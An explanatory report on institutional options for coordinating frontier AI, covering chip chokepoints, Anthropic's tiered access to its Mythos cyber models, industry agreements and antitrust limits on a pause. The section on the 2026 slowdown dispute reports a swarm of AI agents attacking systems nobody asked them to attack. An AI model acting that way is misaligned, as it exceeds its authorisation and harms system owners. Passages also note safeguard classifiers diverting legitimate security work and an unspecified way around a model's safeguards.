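# Institutional options for centralised coordination of advanced AI development and deployment

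## What centralised coordination of AI means and how to recognise it

Centralised coordination of AI is an arrangement in which one institution, rule or technical standard settles a question about AI for many companies, governments or users that would otherwise each settle it alone. The question may be who can buy the most advanced chips, whether a new model is safe enough to release, or which customers get to use it. Such an institution, rule or standard is a coordination point, because many actors' decisions pass through it or adjust to it. It need not be a public body. A company that chooses which banks and hospitals receive its newest model is coordinating them, even if it does not see itself as a coordinator.

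Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Centralisation comes in degrees, and it can be strong at one stage of the work and absent at the next. The most centralised proposals would put all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, into one project. Most arrangements are much narrower. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats government control over AI as a matter of extent and mechanism, and control by companies or standards bodies varies in the same ways.

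### From chips to customers

AI development starts with specialised chips, which companies such as Nvidia design and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make. Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the capacity, often to the developers that train models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens next into six stages. Developers first gather and clean data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model, typically alternating between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a product, release it, and continue to monitor and update it. Customers may be individuals, or other companies that build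 their own products on the model and sell them.

One decision can bind many actors where a few suppliers serve many buyers, and the AI supply chain is most concentrated near its start. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), monitoring AI chip production would require watching fewer than 20 fabrication plants. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that the memory and lithography machines used in chipmaking also come from a handful of suppliers. However, it notes that chips buyers already own are considerably harder to track than new ones leaving the factory.

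*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of concentration across the whole chain, based on business relationships extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. Among 740 companies with ties in chips and computing, the ties were as concentrated as if about 18 companies held equal shares of them. The equivalent figure was about 28 for models (out of 1,204 companies) and about 38 for data (out of 559). These figures count reported relationships but ignore their size, and the search began from 36 large model developers, so they show the industry's general shape but are weak evidence of market share.

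In a ranking of organisations from supplier to buyer, TSMC was at the top, and US federal agencies and the US military were near the bottom. As customers, governments depend on nearly everyone else in the chain. Their power over it comes from legal authority over the companies further up, which a map of who supplies whom does not show.

### Development and deployment

Coordination of development concerns what developers train, which of them train it, and how fast, while coordination of deployment concerns who may use a finished model and for what.

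Chip allocation is one way to coordinate AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips first, or even exclusively, to one US-led partnership of governments and companies. Other licensed users would get the chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Such a scheme need not forbid rivals from training frontier models, but it would keep them a chip generation behind. Laws that impose duties once a model's training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) exceeds a threshold also affect development, though less strongly.

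The clearest recent example for deployment is an order that the US government sent to the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order required the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It did not require Anthropic to stop training any models, but it covered the company's own foreign employees. An order about who may use a model can therefore also affect the laboratory that develops it.

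Controls on training and controls on deployment can each catch problems that the other misses. A rule about public release still lets a developer run the model inside the company, where, as Bengio and colleagues note, outsiders may know very little about it. A limit on training applies too early to separate good uses from bad ones. For example, skill at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and only a decision about deployment can treat those two groups differently.

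### Chokepoints and focal standards

A chokepoint is a coordination point that actors cannot avoid because it controls something they need. For example, an online shop that Visa and Mastercard both refuse to serve may still trade lawfully, but many of its customers will have no convenient way to pay.

A focal standard is a coordination point that actors adopt by choice because others use it, such as the QWERTY keyboard layout. Hardly anyone uses another layout, although everyone is free to. Typists learn QWERTY because it is on the keyboards they use, and manufacturers keep making it because typists know it.

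A focal standard and a chokepoint can look alike from the outside, and the first can turn into the second. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how this happens in economic networks. Newcomers tend to join the network that already has the most members, which makes it more useful still. Eventually a challenger has to offer a better product and also persuade many users to switch at the same time. At that point a government with authority over the network can use it to shut others out.

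Their main case is Swift, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions. According to Swift's own history, *Our story*, 239 banks from 15 countries founded it as a cooperative in 1973. Membership was voluntary, and the banks founded it partly because a large New York bank was promoting its own messaging system and competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. By 1997 the European Commission had concluded that Swift held a monopolistic position and had to admit more institutions, which increased the world's reliance on it. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it.

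An international anti-money-laundering body asked for Swift's records in 1992, and Swift refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, and Swift handed data over. In March 2012, under pressure from Washington, the European Union banned messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Swift, a Belgian company bound by that decision, disconnected them and called this an "extraordinary and unprecedented step". In 2018 it cut off Iranian banks again, although this time only the United States was threatening sanctions and the European Union was opposed.

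Size was not enough to bring this about. Farrell and Newman argue that a state also needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic institutions able to use it. They draw a comparison with the internet, where the United States had jurisdiction over the most important companies and could obtain information from them, but lacked the institutions to demand that they cut other countries off. A government may therefore be able to see what passes through a hub without being able to close it.

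The order to Anthropic was an export control, which makes it different from the Swift case. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted that the order came ten days after President Trump had set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced AI systems before release, but the order did not make that vetting compulsory. The episode does illustrate that a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme also has to consider what other powers the same government holds.

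### Weights, API access and open-weight release

Whether anyone can withdraw a model after release depends on who holds its weights. These are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.

With API (application programming interface) access, the model runs on computers that the provider controls, and customers send it requests over the network. They receive answers but never the model's weights, so the provider can cut a customer off simply by not answering. Chatbot apps work the same way. This is why the June order could take effect so quickly. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and the models were offline that evening. A US official later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Although the order named only foreign nationals,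 Anthropic switched the two models off for all customers to be certain of complying.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users run their own copies on their own or rented computers, so the developer cannot refuse their requests, withdraw the model or make anyone install a corrected version. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that users can also remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further. Open weights also have benefits, because researchers can inspect the model, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a small language can adapt it to their needs.

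Once an open-weight model is published, no single decision can bind everybody. *Responsibility follows control* therefore concludes that blocking such a model means stopping the developer from publishing it, whereas blocking a closed model means stopping the provider from offering access, which can be done at any time and reversed.

How much control remains after a model's weights are published is disputed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban would still have a considerable effect, because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are within reach of US law. It concedes that the law does not easily reach facilities abroad. Bengio and colleagues similarly hold that removing a model from the big platforms is a significant barrier to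 casual misuse, but that a motivated person can still find a copy. A ban after release would therefore reduce the number of people using a dangerous model, but the remaining users would include those most determined to misuse it.

Closed models can also spread beyond their developers' control. Someone who steals a model's weights has everything a download would have provided. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they also report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Capabilities can spread more slowly through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Customers who lose access to a closed model may also be able to switch to an open-weight one, since the best open-weight models were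 less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026. Losing access matters most when the closed model can do something that no downloadable model can do yet.

### Why some want central coordination and others fear it

One argument for coordination is that it could stop developers from racing each other. Every developer might prefer to move more slowly and carefully if the others did too, but none gains by slowing down alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyses this as a coordination failure, which a body with authority over all the developers could in principle end. It also reports the counterargument that the benefits of rapid deployment outweigh the harms of racing, in which case there is no failure to correct.

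Misuse is a second reason. One careless release of model weights could permanently give everyone access to a dangerous capability, and other developers' caution would then do little to prevent misuse. Security is a third reason. Companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have, and Bengio and colleagues expect some of the protections that weights need, such as secure hardware supply chains, to take years.

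The opposing worry is that a body powerful enough to stop every dangerous project could also use that power for other purposes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* itself warns that a single global project might be worse than the race it replaced.

Another fear is of mistakes that nobody can correct, and the June order illustrates it. Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specifics. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which exposed nothing that other public models could not already find. Because the letter did not give the reasons for the order, the public could not tell that day whether a great many people had lost a product over a minor finding or whether the speed of the shutdown was justified.

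Critics also fear capture, in which established companies bend the rules to suit themselves. This can happen without any lobbying. For example, a seemingly neutral rule that requires developers to monitor their users and withdraw access on demand favours API providers, because open-weight developers cannot comply with it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects on these grounds to restrictions that fall unevenly on open development, and would permit powerful open models unless there is strong evidence against them.

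### Five questions for any arrangement

The details of an arrangement determine which of these hopes and fears apply, and its name is a poor guide to those details. Five questions help identify them.

1. What is decided? It may be who gets chips, what a developer may train, when a model comes out, or who can use it. Some bodies only collect information, which is a weaker power than stopping a release but still a power.

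2. Who decides? The organisation that runs a hub may not be the one that gives the orders. Swift maintains that it "has no authority to make sanctions decisions", and in 2012 the decision did come from the Council of the European Union.

3. What makes refusal costly? The cost may be a fine, the loss of chips or customers, or simply the nuisance of being incompatible with everyone else. This is what tells a chokepoint from a focal standard. Where refusal costs almost nothing, the arrangement binds only those who already agree with it.

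4. Who stays outside? Usually this includes developers in other jurisdictions and people who already hold downloaded weights. If the outsiders are also the likeliest source of harm, the arrangement may burden the careful and miss its target.

5. Who can review the decision? A court, a parliament or an independent panel might, provided that it can see the evidence and act before the damage is permanent. Sometimes the only way back is political. For the Iranian banks it ran through the negotiations over their country's nuclear programme, and the 2012 ban came off as part of the deal that ended them.

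## Company access tiers: Anthropic's Mythos models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it would not sell to the general public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. Through Project Glasswing, the company instead offered the model to organisations it chose, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic has since turned this hand-picked list into a standing system of access tiers, with application forms, identity checks and grounds for refusal.

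### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the launch, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

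Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the danger came from general improvements. The company had no separate hacking component to leave out, so it had to either withhold the whole model, including its useful capabilities, or find a way to block particular uses. Other developers could also expect their models to become similarly dangerous just through general improvements.

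Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Nine were technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also became trusted partners, meaning organisations approved to use a frontier model before or instead of the general public. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure usage).

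On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first 200 recipients this way is reasonable, but it favours large organisations. The same announcement estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

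### One model under two names

Anthropic also wanted to sell the model's other abilities. In late May, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company had made "swift progress" on safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it still did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards had improved by then or the company had lowered its standard.

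Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has classifiers, automated filters that look for risky requests, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. When they flagged a request in Fable 5, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Mythos has fewer of these restrictions and is for users Anthropic has vetted. Because both run on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, the company can give two customers different permissions without training two models, which it could not do with an open-weight model.

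The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a vetted penetration tester is still subject to the biology safeguards.

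The filters seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the difference to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. The difference is much larger for security professionals, because the public models block most cyber work.

### How the three tiers work

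*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older program that had given vetted security teams relaxed safeguards on its less capable models. Members of all three new tiers can use the same models, including Mythos, but the safeguards allow more kinds of work at higher tiers. Nobody needs approval for everyday tasks such as reviewing their own code or patching known flaws.

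The programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
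| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer | None |

Applicants must first identify themselves. An individual needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Red Team applicants must also show that they attack systems professionally and with permission. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and produce a recent report, contract or client reference.

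Applicants must then attest to their own security, since anyone who stole an approved account would get the less restricted model. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and replacement of API keys, the codes that let software reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will not be allowed. The Red Team tier adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for some requirements and enforces others itself. For example, if an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

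Members also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Banks and government agencies often cannot accept this, and some customers have exemptions. In September, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) described a planned alternative that would run automated monitoring while the data stays on infrastructure the customer controls.

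Anthropic prohibits some activities at every access level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells to clients. Its staff may use Mythos and give clients a finished report, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients give the model their own instructions.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons the company might turn an organisation away. These included an identity that Anthropic could not confirm, a business outside cyber defence, the local legal environment, and the risk that someone would divert the capability or a government would compel access to it. Anthropic was also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

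A rejected applicant keeps access to the public models and any lower tier it qualified for, and may reapply after seven days with better evidence. The rules do not provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI, whose cyber-defence programme is called Daybreak, also vets the users of its least restricted models. By June it had a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which security researchers and organisations approved by OpenAI could use to find bugs, study malware and analyse attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before applying to Anthropic's, and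 considers the two similar.

Google similarly gave selected cyber-defence organisations access to its Gemini 4 Argon model through a Fairwind Program before releasing it generally, as Park (2026) noted on a Korean developer forum in *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*. Each company makes its own admission decisions, so an organisation can belong to more than one scheme. For example, the security firm Escape announced its admission to Anthropic's programme the day after announcing its admission to OpenAI's.

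### What the defenders have found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher. The survey counts flaws found rather than fixed, and attackers can still use unfixed flaws.

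Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows how much work it takes to get from finding a flaw to repairing it. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. By late May, human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be as severe as the model had estimated.

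At that point Anthropic had reported about 530 severe flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had patched 75 of them. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the totals for all severities at 1,596 reported and 97 fixed. These numbers are from early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and some fixes go unannounced, so the final share fixed will be higher. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

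Companies that scan their own code can repair it faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This suggests that a shortage of people to write and install patches now limits security more than a lack of access to the best model does. Anthropic has moved some of its support accordingly, with a $35 million fund for open-source security in August and free scans for open-source projects in October. When it announced the scans, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

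The safeguards also stop people who mean no harm. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company had been deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that some legitimate security work would be diverted to the weaker model. Anthropic said at the launch that diversions occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people using Fable to write emails or business software, so the rate for security professionals could be many times higher. Anthropic expected wrongful diversions to decline. It later changed Fable 5's biology filters, which substantially reduced false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The system may still refuse permitted work, even for approved members of the cyber programme.

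### Is Anthropic acting as a regulator?

Axios argued in June that Anthropic and OpenAI had become a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

The tiers resemble professional licensing. Anthropic sets the qualifications, checks identities, monitors the work and can revoke permission. It also sets security requirements for members' offices and decides which services a security firm may build on the model. Members advertise their admission much as they would a licence, as the security company ArmorCode did in August (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

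However, Anthropic can license only its own model. A firm that it rejects can legally do the same work with other tools, and can apply to OpenAI. The firm loses whatever advantage Mythos has over the next best model it can get. In April that advantage was large, and Anthropic's list nearly determined who could get this level of skill. The list has become less decisive as other developers have released strong cyber models.

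A public licensing authority would normally have to give reasons for its decisions and defend them before a court or tribunal. Anthropic's rules contain no equivalent requirement, so "gatekeeper" describes the company better than "regulator" in the two lower tiers. Specialized Access is closer to public licensing because the US government takes part in every review. A refusal in that tier could reflect state policy even though it is presented as the company's decision, and the applicant may have no way of knowing whether it does.

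In April, Anthropic wrote that an independent body bringing together companies and public institutions might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term. But six months later, it kept the decisions for itself and involved the government only for the top tier.

### Who benefits from the head start

The argument for the tiers is that defenders who get a powerful tool some months before attackers can fix the worst vulnerabilities first. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight systems in twelve days, work that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Releasing the unrestricted model to everyone in April would have let attackers work just as fast.

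But the arrangement also suits Anthropic commercially. It can sell its most powerful model while limiting the most alarming uses to customers it knows. Axios noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering going public. The free credits introduced some of the world's largest companies to a product they would later have to pay for. Anthropic's filters also diverted requests connected with distillation, which protects the company from competitors as well as the public from misuse. These benefits don't make the security argument wrong, but they give Anthropic a commercial interest in how it judges the model's danger and who can be trusted with it.

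The head start has also been uneven. All eleven launch partners were American. After the June export-control order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval, and Park describes Mythos 5.1 as open only to certain US organisations until the October reform. On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector teams in a part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. Foreign organisations can now apply to the programme, but those in countries whose governments might compel access are at a disadvantage. The October reform helped small organisations, since even a single researcher can get Mythos for defensive work, but the higher tiers still require staff, certificates and paperwork that a small hospital or a volunteer project is unlikely to have.

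Anthropic did not expect its advantage to last. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class 6 to 12 months later, a period that began in December 2026. Anthropic's cheaper models have already caught up with its earlier restricted ones. On a test of simulated cyberattacks, Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each developer used different tasks, so scores are only loosely comparable across companies.

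This is why the October programme covers a range of models, with a promise to include future ones. Each new generation can give vetted defenders another head start, provided the restricted model is still ahead of what attackers can get elsewhere. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, attackers will have the same capability without needing approval for access, and the most important flaws will be those that Glasswing's partners found but nobody has yet repaired.

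## Agreements among AI companies

Anthropic's access tiers apply only to its own models, so a dangerous capability that Anthropic withholds from the public can still appear in a rival's product. AI companies could address this by agreement, without a government. They could share information about threats, disclose dangerous discoveries jointly, adopt the same safety thresholds (test results at which a developer must add protections or stop), or slow down together. A company gives up very little by passing on a warning, but it can lose revenue and its lead by slowing down. An agreement to slow down may also be illegal in the United States.

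### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes common practices for testing and securing frontier models, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. For example, if one member discovers a phrasing that gets past its safeguards, it can warn the others before criminals try it on their models.

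The Forum cannot block a release or fine a member, and a company that leaves can keep selling its models. The six companies above do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. The public sees little of what members tell each other, so it is hard to judge how much the exchange achieves.

AI companies still largely set their own safety thresholds. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define the capability levels that trigger stricter protections, using their own tests and decision-makers. The same capability could therefore trigger protections at one company but not at another. Anthropic has also proposed that a developer be allowed to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes the threshold without them. This is commercially understandable, but it would make every company's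 safeguards depend on those of the least careful company.

Some companies cooperate directly. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). A year later, both companies and more than 100 others signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

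### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

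The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency publicly urged a faster move to the new standards. The companies gave their own explanation three days later, but withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both companies brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

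Secrecy gives defenders time but also makes their work harder. A bank that reads the statement knows it should hurry, but not which of its systems is most exposed. Outside researchers cannot check the findings. However, The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

Withholding the methods works only if both companies do it, because if either published, the other's silence would be pointless. Neither has much reason to publish, since doing so would bring some prestige but also expose the company's own systems and customers before they had switched. The main risk comes from outside the agreement because, as the companies pointed out, laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

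### Why a pause is harder to keep

Each company in an agreement to pause has a strong reason to break it. Suppose two companies, A and B, lead the field, and each decides every month whether to pause or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting profits and the risk of disaster.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
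| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Companies A and B both prefer a joint pause, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 1 to each. But if B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each.

A promise to pause does not change these numbers, but a penalty can. Suppose monitors catch a cheating company with probability *p*, and the company then loses *F*. Racing while the other pauses is then worth 5 − *pF* on average, so a company gains nothing by cheating once *pF* reaches 2. The penalty must be at least 2 if monitors catch every breach, 4 if they catch half, and 20 if they catch one in ten. Without a penalty, even perfect monitoring leaves the reward for cheating at 5.

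If the pause continues from month to month, the companies can punish each other by going back to racing. If B discovers A's breach after one month and both race from then on, A gains 2 in the month it cheats but loses 2 in every later month, because it gets 1 instead of 3. The pause then holds if A values each month at least half as much as the previous one. Slower monitoring requires the companies to be more patient. If B needs six months to discover the breach, A must value each month at least 89% as much as the previous one.

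Retaliation fails if a few months of secret racing would give A a permanent lead, because B could no longer catch up. If progress by a third developer outside the agreement makes the joint pause worth less than 1 to A and B, they will no longer want to pause, however good the monitoring is.

The real companies' payoffs are unknown, but some of their employees describe the same pressure. In July 2026, senior staff from several leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

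### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

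Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

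Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. For the second, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that the work did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He also promised that OpenAI would allow embedded evaluators, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. Within days, OpenAI said it was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

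Amodei and Altman disagreed less than it seemed. Altman was probably right that companies could start using embedded evaluators and doing joint safety research immediately, because neither requires them to limit what they sell. A common limit on the pace of progress is legally much riskier, and Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some forms of coordination would need government support.

The evaluators could provide the monitoring that a pause needs. In October Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the two-company example,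 Anthropic's commitment raises *p* but adds little to *F* beyond the damage to its reputation from a bad report.

Officials in Washington were mostly hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Some senators had tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. By October the companies were asking for more, or at least officials thought they were. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would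 cover a coordinated slowdown, and reports that the administration accused the companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors.

The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

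### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so AI companies take a legal risk if they promise each other to slow down. A company may still decide on its own to delay a model, and companies may jointly ask the government for rules that would slow all of them.

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 are an example of lawful cooperation. Each company learned about faults in its own products and stayed free to decide what to release, when and at what price. A promise by the leading developers not to release a stronger model before 2028 would be unlawful, because it would directly restrict output and customers could not get a better product from any of them.

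A safety motive would probably not make such a promise lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Shared safety thresholds are an intermediate case, because agreeing on how to measure a dangerous capability resembles ordinary standard-setting, but agreeing that everyone will stop at a certain score is closer to limiting output.

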